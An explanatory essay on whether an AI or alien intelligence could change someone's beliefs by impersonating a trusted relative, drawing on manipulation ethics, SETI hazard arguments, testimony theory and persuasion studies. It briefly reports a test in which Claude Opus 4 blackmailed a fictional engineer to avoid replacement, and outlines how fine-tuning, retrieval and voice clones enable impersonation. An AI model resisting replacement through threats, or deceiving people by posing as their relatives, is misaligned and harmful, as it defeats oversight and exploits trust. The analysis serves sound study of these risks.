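# Could a non-human intelligence change a person's beliefs by posing as a trusted relative?

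## What the concern is and the ideas it rests on

A non-human intelligence might change a person's beliefs by sending messages that seem to come from someone they trust, such as a parent. "Non-human intelligence" means any reasoning sender that is not human. The worry has roots in discussions of messages from extraterrestrials, but people now mostly have AI systems in mind, since these can imitate a particular person's writing style and voice.

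Suppose a woman called Ruth gets a message that her mother didn't write, in the thread where her mother has texted her for years. It has her mother's double spaces and usual sign-off, and it mentions the night their tent flooded at the lake. According to the message, Ruth's brother Danny has taken money out of their mother's account three times since March, each time on a day he came to visit, and Ruth should stop believing what he tells her.

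Ruth is the target, the person whose beliefs or behaviour the sender wants to change. Her mother is the imitated person, whose identity the sender borrows. The sender can forge or exploit three things separately: the argument, the identity and the channel. The argument is what the message says, here about the three withdrawals and three visits. The identity is who seems to be saying it, and the double spaces, the sign-off and the tent all point to Ruth's mother. The channel is the number or account the message comes from.

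Any one of these can easily be genuine when another is not. A thief with the mother's unlocked phone can text Ruth through the real channel under a false identity, while the mother herself might text from a borrowed phone that Ruth doesn't recognise. The argument can be sound whoever sends it, because Danny may really have taken the money. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), which explain part of the EU's AI Act, similarly distinguish authenticity, which is whether content really has the source or origin it appears to have, from truthfulness, which is whether what it says is correct. A "deep fake" under the Act can mislead about either, but the definition covers only images, audio and video, so a phone call in the mother's voice could be a deep fake, but Ruth's text message is not one, however good the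 imitation.

The sender's identity matters so much because Ruth cannot see her mother's bank statements. She has to rely on testimony, which is someone's word taken as a reason to believe what they say. If the same message carried a stranger's name, she would lose most of her reason to believe it, even though the argument would be unchanged.

### What it takes to produce such a message

A language model is an AI system that developers train on large amounts of text to produce and respond to language. Training adjusts a very large set of internal numbers so that the model gets better at predicting the next word or piece of a word. To write, the model picks a likely next piece, adds it to the text and repeats. Developers also train it to follow instructions, so a user can ask for a text message in the style of a worried mother.

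Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller set of examples. If the examples are several years of one woman's messages, the model's predictions shift towards her vocabulary, punctuation and usual message length.

In retrieval, a program stores the old messages, searches them for passages relevant to the current conversation, and gives those passages to the model along with its instructions. The model itself doesn't change. If Ruth's mother mentioned the flooded tent in a text years ago, the program could find that text and the model could work the detail into Ruth's message. Fine-tuning generally helps most with manner and retrieval with facts, and a sender can use both.

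A voice clone is synthetic speech that sounds like a specific person. Software extracts the features of a voice (its pitch, timbre, accent and rhythm) from recordings and reads any text aloud in that voice. It supplies only the sound, so the words must come from a language model or a human.

All of this draws on data about Ruth's mother, whereas personalisation, which means fitting a message to facts about its recipient, draws on data about Ruth, such as her existing resentment of Danny or her worries about money. A sender could do well at one and badly at the other. To get the message into the right thread on Ruth's phone, the sender also needs her mother's phone or account, or some way of faking her mother's number.

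### Persuasion, manipulation, impersonation and belief hijacking

Persuasion is changing what someone believes or does by communicating with them. Some writers use the word only for honest argument, but El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, use it for both manipulation and rational persuasion, which relies on relevant facts and sound reasons. The broad sense is more useful here because an observer cannot immediately tell which of the two changed someone's mind. Persuasion by an AI system also does not have to be deliberate. Burtell and Woodside (2023), in *Artificial Influence*, leave intent out of their definition because a system can shift its users' beliefs without its designers planning it, and because it is hard to say whether the system "intended" anything.

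Manipulation is harder to define. A workable definition is influence that deceives someone or that bypasses or exploits their judgement, but this combines competing theories. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) sorts most theories into three rough groups. Some philosophers think manipulation bypasses reason, for instance because the target doesn't notice the influence. Some think it is trickery, which gets a person to adopt a false belief, an emotion that doesn't fit the situation, or a bad reason that looks like a good one. Others think it can be pressure that stops short of coercion, such as nagging or emotional blackmail. Theories based on secrecy or deceit don't cover a teenager who openly nags for a new phone. Combining the theories covers more cases but doesn't explain what those cases have in common.

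The message to Ruth is trickery on any reading, because it gives her a false belief about who is speaking. It is much less clear whether it bypasses her reason. She may reason perfectly well that her mother is honest and can see her own account, so if she says the money is gone, it probably is. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) uses testimony as a counterexample to the bypassing theory, because people often accept what a credible source tells them without consciously weighing it, yet telling someone something is hardly manipulation. Ruth's inference fails because the sender gave her one false premise, that her mother is speaking, and not because she trusts her mother. A cleverer person would be no safer unless she thought to question that premise.

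Impersonation is presenting a message as coming from a specific person who did not send it. The deception is only about the sender's identity, so everything else in the message can be true. Inventing a doctor to support a health claim is also deceptive, but it is not impersonation, because the sender imitates no real doctor and has no existing relationship to exploit.

Belief hijacking is covertly steering a person's beliefs to serve the sender's goals, so that the person thinks the change is well founded. The term isn't standard, and researchers who study AI systems tend to use "manipulation" for something very close to it. *CogManip* (2026), a benchmark for manipulative behaviour in chatbots, defines manipulation as covert influence that bypasses rational deliberation and serves goals the manipulator has already set. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) describes manipulation as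 most dangerous when the target doesn't fully realise how or why their judgement is shifting. If the sender is an AI system, the goals may be a human operator's or whatever the system's training has led it to pursue.

Because the target must think the change well founded, her endorsement of the new belief is a poor test of whether she was rationally persuaded. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes rational persuasion as honest argument that leaves people authentically endorsing their new beliefs, but Ruth also sincerely endorses hers, without knowing how she came by it. A better test is whether she would keep the belief, on the same grounds, once she learned who had sent the message. The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* take a similar approach, describing manipulation as leading people to decisions they might not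 have made with full awareness of the influences on them. The grounds must be the same because Ruth might check the bank statements, find that the withdrawals are real, and keep the belief for that new reason.

Impersonation and belief hijacking can each occur without the other. An AI adviser that never pretends to be someone else could still distort a person's beliefs by leaving out, month after month, information that doesn't suit its operator. A friend who borrows a phone and sends prank messages as its owner is impersonating them, but doesn't change anyone's beliefs about anything important.

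### Cases near the borders

Suppose first that an AI system openly presents itself as one and uses accurate, relevant figures to convince Ruth that her mother's account is short. It has persuaded her without manipulating her, and that would be true even if it were extraordinarily good at arguing. Superpersuasion, a hypothetical ability to persuade far better than the most persuasive humans, could in principle consist of honest argument alone. But honest argument requires more than true statements, because the choice of which true facts to present can itself be manipulative, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out. El-Sayed and colleagues concede that rational persuasion and manipulation are hard to separate in practice. Their example is a fitness coach who cites proven health benefits but also shames the client about his body. They add that even a purely rational case can do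 harm when a relevant fact is missing, as when one person persuades another to give a child a nutritious meal and neither knows about the child's allergy.

Suppose a man rings a pensioner, tells her he is her grandson and asks for bail money by noon. This is impersonation and manipulation, and for an afternoon it is also belief hijacking. No machine is involved, so the case is a useful comparison for AI. If AI makes a difference, it must be in how convincing the trick is, how little it costs, or how many people it can reach at once. The fraudster also has an easier job than Ruth's deceiver in one respect, since his story only has to hold until the pensioner sends the money. Someone who wants Ruth to distrust her brother needs the belief to last for months, through conversations with him. Burtell and Woodside take a related point from the psychologist Carl Hovland and his colleagues, that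 a person can look persuaded and show no lasting change in behaviour.

When a chatbot openly plays a man's dead father, the man has no false belief about the sender, so under the definition above the chatbot is imitating the father rather than impersonating him. Manipulation is still possible. If the man mentions selling the family home and the chatbot replies, "I always thought you'd keep it", guilt may influence him even though he knows where the line came from. In its guidelines on prohibited practices, the European Commission accepts that deceptive techniques may sometimes distort behaviour despite a notice that the content is artificial.

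Finally, suppose a daughter writes to her father to ask him to stop driving, and has an AI system fix the grammar and soften the opening. The letter is still hers, and EU law treats it in much the same way. The AI Act's marking rules exempt systems that only assist with standard editing, and the European Commission's transparency guidelines waive the duty to announce an AI system where a human has properly reviewed and sent its output. But suppose the father writes back and she lets the system answer, so that for three weeks he argues about the car keys with software using his daughter's name. She has agreed to this and might agree with every word, but she did not send those messages in any sense he would recognise, and he is still deceived despite her consent. The same guidelines would have an AI agent disclose both that it is artificial and whom it is acting for, which seems about the right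 place to draw the line.

### Three outcomes to keep apart

People who say that an imitation "works" may mean different things. Ruth may believe the message is from her mother. She may change her belief about Danny. Or she may act, for example by calling a solicitor to cut off his access to the account.

Researchers usually measure how convincing an impersonation is by its pass rate, the share of conversations in which a judge takes the other party to be the real person. To measure changes in belief, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, asked participants to mark their view on a scale from 0 to 100 before and after talking with a model. They counted people who crossed the midpoint separately from people who moved further in the direction they already leaned, and compared both with a group that read information cards instead. They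 then measured action by giving participants the chance to take steps such as signing a petition or giving up part of a bonus payment. They call their measure "persuasive" efficacy because either fair argument or manipulation could have changed a participant's answer.

An impostor can convince a person that it is their relative without convincing them that what it says is true. Ruth may be certain that the message is from her mother and still think her mother is wrong, perhaps because her mother is 84 and has misplaced money before. People trust their parents on some subjects and not on others, so a test of whether a judge thinks he is talking to his mother doesn't measure whether he would believe what she told him about his brother.

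Belief also doesn't guarantee action. Ruth may believe every word and do nothing, because a solicitor costs money or because acting would ruin Christmas. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) required participants who said they were willing to sign a petition to go to a separate website and enter their name and email address, and counted only those who finished. They connect the gap between belief and action with a distinction political scientists draw between persuasion and mobilisation. Information may change someone's mind, but getting them to do something demanding may take other techniques. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports experiments on attitudes and then, for the same reason, a separate one on charitable giving.

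Suppose, for illustration, that 60 of 100 targets take a message to be genuine, a third of those believe what it says, and a quarter of the believers act on it. Then 5 of the 100 act. That 5% sounds much less alarming than 60%, but it might be enough for a sender with a million addresses, since 50,000 people would act.

The legal consequences can also depend on the later outcomes. The European Commission gives a chatbot that impersonates a friend or relative in a synthetic voice as an example of a deceptive technique, but the AI Act bans such a technique only if it also materially distorts someone's behaviour and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. By contrast, Akbulut and colleagues consider the process of manipulation a harm whatever its outcome, because it disrespects the target's ability to decide for herself.

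Later outcomes can also occur without the earlier ones. Someone who already suspected Danny may act on the message without changing their beliefs. Ruth may think the accusation is nonsense and ring the bank anyway, to be safe. She may even decide the message is fake, delete it, and still find herself watching her brother a little more closely the next time he visits.

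## Arguments about messages from extraterrestrials

SETI, the search for extraterrestrial intelligence, consists mostly of listening for artificial radio signals from other stars. The first radio search took place in 1960. In 1961 the BBC broadcast *A for Andromeda*, a serial by the astronomer Fred Hoyle and John Elliot in which scientists receive instructions for a computer, build it, and find that it is trying to take over. In *Pluribus and the Alien Trojan Horse*, Cooper (2026) traces the worry about dangerous messages to that serial.

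Most arguments that a message from extraterrestrials could be dangerous are about code that infects computers, or instructions for machines that people would regret building. Fewer are about messages that might do harm simply because people read and believe them. A message that seems to come from someone's mother would be an extreme case.

### Harm through meaning alone

Richard Carrigan, a particle physicist at the US laboratory Fermilab, warned in *The Ultimate Hacker* (2004) that signals from space might contain harmful information, and suggested ways to "decontaminate" them. He was mainly worried about something like a computer virus. Computing specialists were unimpressed. *A Science-Fiction Movie-Plot Threat*, a post on Bruce Schneier's security blog, calls it the most bizarre threat of its kind so far. Leech estimated the odds in *Testing the SETI-Hacker Hypothesis*. Even with assumptions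 that favoured the aliens, such as their guessing correctly that our computers use binary code, he put the chance of planting a working, self-spreading virus at about 1 in 10 to the power of 2,008 per attempt. Hackers on Earth do better because they can read the program they are attacking, or send it inputs and watch how it responds. A sender light years away can do neither, so it cannot learn which of its guesses were wrong.

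One argument in Carrigan's second paper doesn't depend on viruses. Centauri Dreams' *The Ultimate SETI Signal* (2006) quotes him as arguing that a message could easily be too large for its underlying intent to show. He estimated that a whole education, through graduate school, would fit into 1 to 10 gigabytes. At 10 kilobytes a second, roughly the rate Leech takes from him, 10 gigabytes would take less than twelve days to send, but people could spend their careers reading it without learning its purpose.

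Hippke and Learned (2018), in *Interstellar Communication. IX. Message Decontamination Is Impossible*, distinguish between harm from a message's meaning and harm from its code. If a message decodes into a simple picture, people can print it and study it on paper, so no virus can hurt them and only its meaning can do damage. For example, they say a threat to blow up the sun could cause panic whether or not it was true, and suggest that a longer text might demoralise a whole culture.

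They are more pessimistic about longer messages, which probably need a computer. They imagine a friendly greeting with an AI attached, which learns our language and answers questions, and a team that runs it on an isolated computer on the Moon. In one scene, the AI offers to cure a guard's daughter, who is dying of cancer, in exchange for something small. The offer exploits the guard's love for her, but the AI doesn't imitate her. They conclude that nobody can make a complex message safe with certainty, but they rate the overall risk as very small and the possible benefit as very large, and they strongly encourage people to read a message if one arrives. Most of the field seems to agree with them about the size of the risk. Cooper quotes Michael Garrett, the vice-chair of an international SETI committee, as calling the concern legitimate, and adds that Garrett and other scientists don't consider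 SETI dangerous.

In *The Global Catastrophic Risks of Finding Extraterrestrial AI Message During SETI*, Alexey Turchin divides a hostile message into a beacon that attracts attention, a lesson in the senders' language, bait, the design of a simple computer, and a program to run on it. The program is an AI, and the bait is meant to get people to run it. The senders might offer help with medicine and energy, or power over other people who have received the message. They might warn of an enemy civilisation and propose an alliance, or promise access to a galactic internet. He accepts that any of these offers could be genuine. A false offer would be manipulation but not impersonation, because the senders would be lying about their intentions without pretending to be anyone in particular. Turchin calls the risk minor because it needs an unlikely combination of conditions, but thinks it deserves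 precautions because the outcome could be human extinction.

In *Memetic Vaccine Against Interdimensional Aliens Infestation*, Steve Lehar compares alien messages to television commercials. Advertisers persuade people that baldness or bad breath causes their troubles and then sell them the remedy. In the same way, aliens who had picked up our early broadcasts could send back "commercials" that present them as benevolent, wise and deeply concerned for our welfare, followed by instructions for a machine that would supposedly solve the world's problems. The machine would instead wipe out competing life and look for more planets to fool. If we were too careful to build something we didn't understand, the aliens might have to make it do something we wanted, such as give us pleasure, and might even supply free samples that expired.

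In Lehar's essay, the senders work out what their audience hopes for and choose an identity to match. They tailor it to a whole species, and it gets little more specific than a wise, kindly alien. A sender addressing one person would most obviously pose as someone that person already trusts.

### Relatives in fiction

In Ray Bradbury's story "Mars Is Heaven!" (1948), the crew of a rocket find a small town on Mars like the ones they grew up in, where their dead relatives are living. The men left to guard the rocket abandon it to join the reunions. That night the captain realises that telepathic Martians may have staged the reunions to make the crew drop their guard, but the Martians kill him and all his men before he can warn anyone.

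Stanisław Lem's novel *Solaris* (1961) is much less clear about motive. An ocean that covers a planet produces living copies of people from the memories of the scientists who study it, and the psychologist Kris Kelvin meets a copy of his lover Harey, who had killed herself. She doesn't try to convince him of anything on the ocean's behalf, and nobody establishes what the ocean is doing. In Carl Sagan's *Contact* (1985), the astronomer Ellie Arroway crosses the galaxy and meets an extraterrestrial in the form of her dead father. She knows that it isn't him, and it means her no harm. It imitates her father without trying to pass as him, like the chatbot that openly plays a man's dead father.

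The television series *Pluribus* (2025) comes closest to combining this tradition with SETI. Scientists make a virus from instructions in a radio signal, and it merges almost everyone on Earth into a single mind. When the merged mind wants to help Manousos, one of the few immune people, it sends his own mother, and he refuses her help.

Of these, only Bradbury's Martians deceive people about their identity to change how those people act. But in all four stories the alien can learn what humans know, whether by telepathy, by copying memories or by absorbing the relative. Without this ability, the author would have to explain how an alien knew what somebody's mother was like. In three of the four, the imitated person is also dead, so nobody can check with them.

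### The argument in six premises

Carrigan, Turchin, Lehar, and Hippke and Learned all stop short of a sender that imitates one particular person, so the argument for that version has to be assembled from parts of theirs. It needs six premises:

1. A sender wants to influence people on Earth.
2. People on Earth can understand its message.
3. The sender knows enough about one person's relative to imitate them.
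4. The message reaches that person through a channel the relative might plausibly use.
5. The target doesn't check who sent it.
6. The target acts on it.

A sender that only wants to change beliefs does not need the last premise, as long as the target believes what she reads. Otherwise, all six premises must hold for the sender to succeed.

### Would a sender want influence, and could we understand it?

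Turchin lists several possible motives, including destroying future competitors, preparing a base for a spacecraft, and making a work of art, but his main argument doesn't depend on guessing what aliens want. He supposes that one civilisation, perhaps by accident, sends a message that makes its recipients send more copies. Humanity devotes perhaps a hundred-millionth of its resources to messages to the stars, whereas a civilisation taken over by such a message might devote a large share. Turchin puts the difference at a factor of about ten million. One such civilisation among ten million ordinary ones would then send as many signals as all the others combined, so a listener would be as likely to hear from it as from one of the others.

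This shows at most that hostile messages could be common if such a message ever got started. The SETI astronomer Seth Shostak, in *Scientists say space aliens could hack our planet* (2018), doubts that anyone would bother. He finds it hard to think of anything we could do for advanced aliens that they couldn't do more easily themselves, and compares the idea to modern humans threatening Neanderthals with nuclear war unless they wash our cars. One of Lehar's readers asked why intelligent life should want to copy itself no matter what, when cooperation might serve it better. Nobody can settle whether aliens would have a motive, so it is best to treat the premise as possible. But posing as a relative requires a more specific motive than Turchin's argument does. An alien with plans for Earth has no obvious interest in Ruth, because her mother's bank account is of no use to it. It would have to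 pick a person whose decision affected those plans, such as Hippke and Learned's guard.

Shostak also doubts that receivers would preserve the content of a message. SETI receivers average incoming signals over seconds or minutes, which makes faint signals easier to detect but turns any message in them into what he calls "digital goo". This is a good reason to think that today's searches are safe until they find a signal, but a weaker reason to think that a message could never get through, because astronomers who found an artificial signal would presumably want to record it in detail. Turchin's beacon is meant to make them point better instruments at a weaker signal nearby.

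People who receive a message also have to understand it. Shostak expects a real message to make as little sense to us as a digital television signal would have made to Guglielmo Marconi, the radio pioneer. Critics in online forums argue that the sender would have to design a signal that means the same thing to most of the civilisations that might pick it up, without knowing anything about their senses, languages or computers. Two people who meet without a common language can at least point at the same rock. The critics add that a longer message gives the sender more to get wrong, so an entire AI would be far harder to convey than a short statement.

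In 1960 the mathematician Hans Freudenthal published Lincos, a language for talking to aliens that starts from mathematics. Turchin would start with pictures, since eyes have evolved independently 50 to 100 times on Earth, and would then use them to teach the symbols for electronic parts, which anyone with a radio receiver should recognise. This might well work for a circuit diagram, because the same physics applies to both sides. It would not help with a sentence such as "Danny has taken money out of my account", which depends on brothers, banks and English. A message that imitates a relative has to be in the relative's own language, down to the punctuation. The sender would need to learn that language before writing, whereas a program that people run here could learn it afterwards.

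### What could a sender know about one person's mother?

Radio signals travel at the speed of light, so signals that leave Earth in 2026 would reach a sender 50 light years away in 2076. If the sender replied at once, the reply would reach Earth in 2126. By then Ruth, Danny and Ruth's mother, who is 84 in 2026, would all be dead.

The sender can't avoid this by starting earlier. In 2026 it is receiving signals that left Earth in 1976, when Ruth's mother was in her thirties and had never sent a text message. By the time the sender's message arrives, its information is at least two years old for every light year of distance. To imitate a woman from material less than ten years old, the sender would have to be within five light years, and the only star system that close is Alpha Centauri.

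A distant sender would lack not only recent news about us but also private information. Shostak pointed out in 2018 that anyone more than 40 light years away couldn't yet know that we have personal computers. That news travels another light year every year, so more distant senders could learn it later. But the transmissions that Lehar and Leech imagine aliens picking up are radio and television broadcasts, which have never carried Ruth's mother's private messages, so a sender could watch all of our television without learning how she signs off.

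The best-known argument that a sufficiently intelligent sender could work it out anyway comes from a short story by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. *That Alien Message* (Yudkowsky, 2008) imagines a world of unusually clever humans who see the stars begin to flicker, transmitting one bit per second. They receive some four million bits in about six weeks, then another batch every ten years. From these they work out much of the physics of the senders' universe and then begin to guess at the senders' psychology. The senders think far more slowly and suspect nothing. The humans eventually persuade them to grant internet access, and go on to build tiny machines in the senders' world. All of this takes three days for the senders and half a billion years for the humans.

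The humans in the story stand for a fast AI and the slow aliens stand for us. Yudkowsky claims that the amount anyone can infer from given data is limited, but that the limit is much higher than people assume. He thinks a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would be considering general relativity as a hypothesis by the third frame.

Yudkowsky also says that one more bit can't be expected to rule out more than half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by probability, and that a bit with no correlation to a fact carries no information about it. The first limit is no obstacle to imitating Ruth's mother, since picking one person out of eight billion takes only 33 bits (2 to the power of 33 is about 8.6 billion), and the people in the story received that many in 33 seconds. The second limit is a serious obstacle. A film of a falling apple contains information about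 gravity because apples fall according to the same laws everywhere, but a television broadcast from Earth is much the same whether or not one family's tent once flooded at a lake. Yudkowsky would count even the faintest correlation, and perhaps an immense intelligence could use our broadcasts to invent a believable mother, but it still wouldn't have the information to imitate Ruth's.

The humans in his story also make their big advances after the aliens start answering them. Until then, they have a theory of physics and some guesses about psychology, but no way to try something and see what happens. Leech's hacker had the same problem, as does a distant sender who wants to sound like a particular woman.

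A sender close to Earth has neither problem. Hippke and Learned mention proposals to look for alien probes in orbit around the Earth or the Moon, buried on the Moon, or in the Kuiper belt, a region of icy bodies beyond Neptune. A radio signal takes about 1.3 seconds to arrive from the Moon. A probe there could listen for decades, send a message and observe the result, although it would still have to break the encryption on private messages or get them some other way. An alien program running on Earth would be even better placed. Turchin thinks that once such an AI reached the internet, it could learn all it needed about life here within days. The premise about knowledge therefore rules out distant broadcasters but not a nearby probe or a program on Earth, though there is no evidence that either exists.

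### Channel, checking and action

A message from another star would arrive at a radio telescope, and Ruth would hear about it on the news. Nobody would mistake it for a text from her mother. To put it in her mother's thread on Ruth's phone, the sender would have to take control of part of the phone network from light years away, which is the blind attack that Leech showed to be hopeless. A distant broadcaster would therefore fail even if it knew all about the tent. A probe near the Earth could transmit on the right frequencies but would still have to pass as a phone the network recognised. An AI with internet access would have far less trouble. Turchin describes one that earns money online, orders goods and hires people to receive them. These people follow its instructions without knowing what their employer is. They act on a false belief about the sender, so this is the closest case in his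 paper to the message Ruth received.

Cooper explains that good practice in SETI requires a second observatory to confirm a detection. Confirmation shows that the signal is real and comes from space, but not whether the senders are honest. Ruth's position is easier in one way, because she can ring her mother. She can also reply with a question, such as what they ate on the night of the flood. With a sender 50 light years away, that exchange would take a century. A program on Earth could answer within seconds, and might answer correctly if it had the mother's old messages.

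Impostors in fiction imitate the dead, which makes checking harder because the dead can't deny having sent a message. But a message from a dead parent is also much more suspicious. Bradbury's captain is sceptical from the start for this reason, but he still goes to bed in the impostors' house.

Imitating a relative looks less effective than the older kind of bait when it comes to the last premise, that the target acts. Turchin argues that if tens of thousands of people have an alien program, someone will run it, if only out of curiosity. That is plausible, and it means that his senders only have to persuade the most reckless person who has the program. Someone who imitates Ruth's mother has to persuade Ruth, and if she does nothing there is nobody else to try. A sender could improve its chances by imitating many people's relatives, but it would need private knowledge about all of them.

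### Premises an AI system already meets

An AI system trained on human text is already on Earth, so the century-long delay doesn't apply to it. It also meets the premise about understanding, since it writes in human languages.

An AI can meet the premise about motive because its goal can come from a human operator. It can also manipulate someone without being asked to. Cooper mentions a test in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 blackmailed a fictional engineer to try to avoid being replaced, though the setting was artificial and the model made a threat without imitating anyone.

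A language model only partly meets the premise about knowledge. Training on an enormous number of people's writing gives it a lot of information about how mothers write to their daughters, far more than a distant broadcaster could have. But it has no information about Ruth's mother's sign-off or the flooded tent unless those happen to be in the training data. Otherwise, someone has to supply her messages through fine-tuning or retrieval, and researchers can then measure how good the imitation is.

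Training doesn't give a model a plausible channel either, so the model depends on someone else for one. Whether the premises about checking and acting hold depends largely on the target.

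## How belief depends on who seems to be speaking

Ruth has only what seems to be her mother's word that Danny has taken the money. Philosophers have disagreed since the eighteenth century about what makes it reasonable to take anyone's word. David Hume, in *Of Miracles* (1748), thought we need evidence that people are reliable. Thomas Reid, in his *Inquiry* (1764, reprinted in *The Philosophy of Reid*), thought we trust people by default and learn to doubt them later.

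### Earned trust and default trust

According to Hume, we believe witnesses only because we have found that their reports usually match the facts. If experience hadn't taught us that most people are inclined to tell the truth and feel ashamed when caught lying, we would not trust them. He also thought that testimony loses force as the reported fact gets more unusual, because our experience of witnesses then conflicts with our experience of the world. He quotes a Roman saying about Cato, whose word carried great authority: "I should not believe such a story were it told me by Cato."

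Reid thought that people have an instinct to tell the truth and a matching instinct to believe what others tell them. He said that even great liars tell a hundred truths for every lie. Small children trust people most and the most experienced adults trust them least, so he concluded that trust does not come from experience. Adults do learn to suspect some testimony, but they still tend to believe what they are told when they have no reason to doubt it.

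The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* covers modern defenses of both views. Hume's successors say that a listener needs positive reasons to think that testimony in general, or this speaker in particular, is reliable. Reid's successors say that she may believe what she hears unless she has a reason to doubt it. One objection to Hume's side is that a three-year-old can't have checked her parents' record, yet surely learns things from them. Some philosophers therefore require positive reasons from adults but not from young children. That fits Ruth well enough, since she believed her mother long before she could check anything and has since collected decades of evidence that she was right to trust her.

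A forger can exploit trust on both Hume's view and Reid's. On Hume's view, Ruth's evidence that her mother is reliable is just as strong when someone else is writing, so the better her mother's record, the more the forger gains from it. On Reid's view, Ruth is entitled to believe the message unless she has a reason to doubt it, and a flawless forgery gives her none. Some of Reid's successors add that listeners must stay alert for signs of falsehood, but alertness helps only if the forgery contains such signs.

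The two views lead to different conclusions when the sender is a stranger. The philosopher Jennifer Lackey imagines aliens dropping a notebook, apparently in English, which reports that hungry tigers have eaten some of the aliens' friends. Nobody has a specific reason to doubt the notebook, but believing it seems foolish, and critics of default trust use the case as an argument against it. If they are right, an alien that writes under its own name starts with very little credibility, so it has a reason to pose as someone the reader already trusts.

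Ruth also has to consider the possibility that her witness is honest and well informed but never made the claim, which Hume's test leaves out. When someone tells Hume that a dead man has come back to life, he asks only whether it is more likely that the witness is lying or mistaken, or that the event happened.

Reid counts the tone of a voice among the natural signs that people understand without being taught, so we hear that a speaker is frightened without having to work it out. Recognising whose voice it is seems closer to what he calls acquired perception, such as a jeweller's ability to tell a real diamond from a counterfeit. In both cases, the sign produces belief directly, which suggests that a frightened call in her mother's voice would convince Ruth before she had reasoned about it. But Reid also observes that children soon learn not to be fooled by mirrors, so people who grow up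 with voice clones may learn to trust a familiar voice less readily.

### How people monitor what others tell them

These philosophers mostly ask when a belief is justified. Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010), in *Epistemic Vigilance*, ask what people actually do, and argue that humans have a set of mental mechanisms that guard against misinformation. They compare this vigilance to walking down a crowded street. People can stroll without worrying about collisions only because they pay some attention to where others are going, and they watch more closely when someone behaves oddly. On this account, vigilance is the opposite of blind trust and makes ordinary trust possible.

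The psychologist Daniel Gilbert and his colleagues had found evidence for something more like blind trust. They showed people statements about the meanings of Hopi words, such as "A Monishna is a star", and then told them whether each one was true. People who were distracted at that moment tended to remember the false statements as true, as if they had first accepted every statement and needed effort to reject the false ones. Sperber and colleagues reply that nobody had any reason to care what a Monishna was. Later experiments by other researchers used statements that would matter if they were false, such as "Patrick is a good father", and the automatic acceptance disappeared. An accusation against her brother matters a lot to Ruth, so she should be vigilant when she reads it.

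People assess a source by its competence, meaning whether it has the right information, and its benevolence, meaning whether it intends to share that information honestly. Ruth's mother does well on both, because she can see her own account and loves her daughter. Ruth may judge her mother accurately, but her mother didn't write the message. Ruth is also unlikely to detect the lie from the sender's manner. Sperber and colleagues report that people find it hard to detect lies from behaviour, even when the liars are three years old, and a text message contains no behaviour to watch.

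People also check whether a message fits what they already believe. If a trusted source contradicts one of the listener's firm beliefs, she has to become less sure of the belief or trust the source less. This check still works when the source's identity is forged, but nobody can compare a message with everything they know. People compare it with whatever related beliefs come to mind as they make sense of it. Ruth may think of Danny's recent visits but not remember that her mother never discusses money by text.

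Hugo Mercier, one of Sperber's co-authors, later argued that vigilance makes people hard to deceive. *AI as a Partner in Learning about, Doing, and Engaging with Science* (2026) accepts this for human speakers, because someone who speaks fluently and confidently will damage their reputation if they keep being wrong. An AI system can sound just as confident without risking anything. Impersonation makes the problem worse, because the reputation at risk is the mother's. If Ruth finds out that the accusation is false but not that her mother didn't send the message, she will blame her mother, and the sender can try again under another name.

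### What a trusted name adds

Hovland and Weiss (1951), in *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*, measured how much difference an apparent source makes. They gave students in a Yale history class a booklet of four articles on current controversies, with an author or publication named at the end of each. One article was about whether anyone could yet build a practical atomic submarine. Some students read it under the name of the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, whom 94% of the class had rated trustworthy, and others read the same text under the name of *Pravda*, the Soviet newspaper, which 1% had rated trustworthy.

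The main analysis covered the 61 students who attended all three sessions. The net change in opinion, meaning the share of cases in which students moved towards the article's position minus the share in which they moved away, was 23.0% for trusted sources and 6.6% for distrusted ones. Students learned about as many facts either way, so the difference was in what they accepted. Because the researchers assigned the names themselves, the study is close to an experiment on false attribution. The results varied by topic. On submarines, the net change was 36% for Oppenheimer and zero for *Pravda*, but on the future of cinemas it was slightly larger for a distrusted gossip columnist than for *Fortune* magazine.

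Hovland and Weiss had no neutral source, so they couldn't tell whether the trusted names had helped or the distrusted ones had done harm. Ruth would want to know how her mother compares with an anonymous stranger, a comparison the study didn't make. The students were also a captive audience reading about public affairs, and they had no family ties to sources such as *Fortune*.

Four weeks later the difference had gone, as net change had fallen to about 12% for the trusted sources and risen to 14% for the distrusted ones. Hovland and Weiss suggest this "sleeper effect" occurs because people forget the content at the same rate whoever it came from, but gradually stop connecting it with the source that made them reject it.

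A belief that rests mainly on a trusted name may fade within weeks, so a sender who wants Ruth to distrust her brother for months would probably have to keep writing. But exposing the forgery may not undo all its effects, because Ruth could still remember the three withdrawals after she has stopped thinking about where she read about them. This second point is less certain, because the students knew from the start whom they distrusted, whereas Ruth would find out afterwards that the message was forged. Hovland and Weiss also expected no sleeper effect where people can't think of the issue without recalling the source, and a mother's accusation against her own son may well be such a case.

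### A worked example

Probability theory can account for both the source of a message and its content. Suppose Ruth thinks, before the message arrives, that there is a 0.10 chance Danny has been taking money. If he has, her real mother would tell her so with probability 0.8, since she might not notice or might keep it to herself. If he hasn't, her mother would still accuse him with probability 0.02, perhaps because she misread a statement. An impostor knows nothing about the account and makes the accusation with probability 0.5 either way.

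Among 10,000 people in Ruth's position, 1,000 would have a guilty brother. If they all heard from their real mothers, 800 of those 1,000 mothers would say he was guilty, and 180 of the other 9,000 would accuse an innocent son by mistake. Of the 980 accusations, 800 would be true, so anyone who receives one should believe it with probability 0.82.

Suppose instead that 95% of the senders are genuine, which leaves 500 impostors:

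- The 9,500 real mothers make 760 true accusations and 171 false ones.
- The 500 impostors make 25 true accusations and 225 false ones.

There are now 1,181 accusations, of which 785 are true, so Ruth's belief that the accusation is true should rise to 0.66. Only 931 of the 1,181 come from real mothers, so the probability that her own mother sent the message should fall from 0.95 to 0.79.

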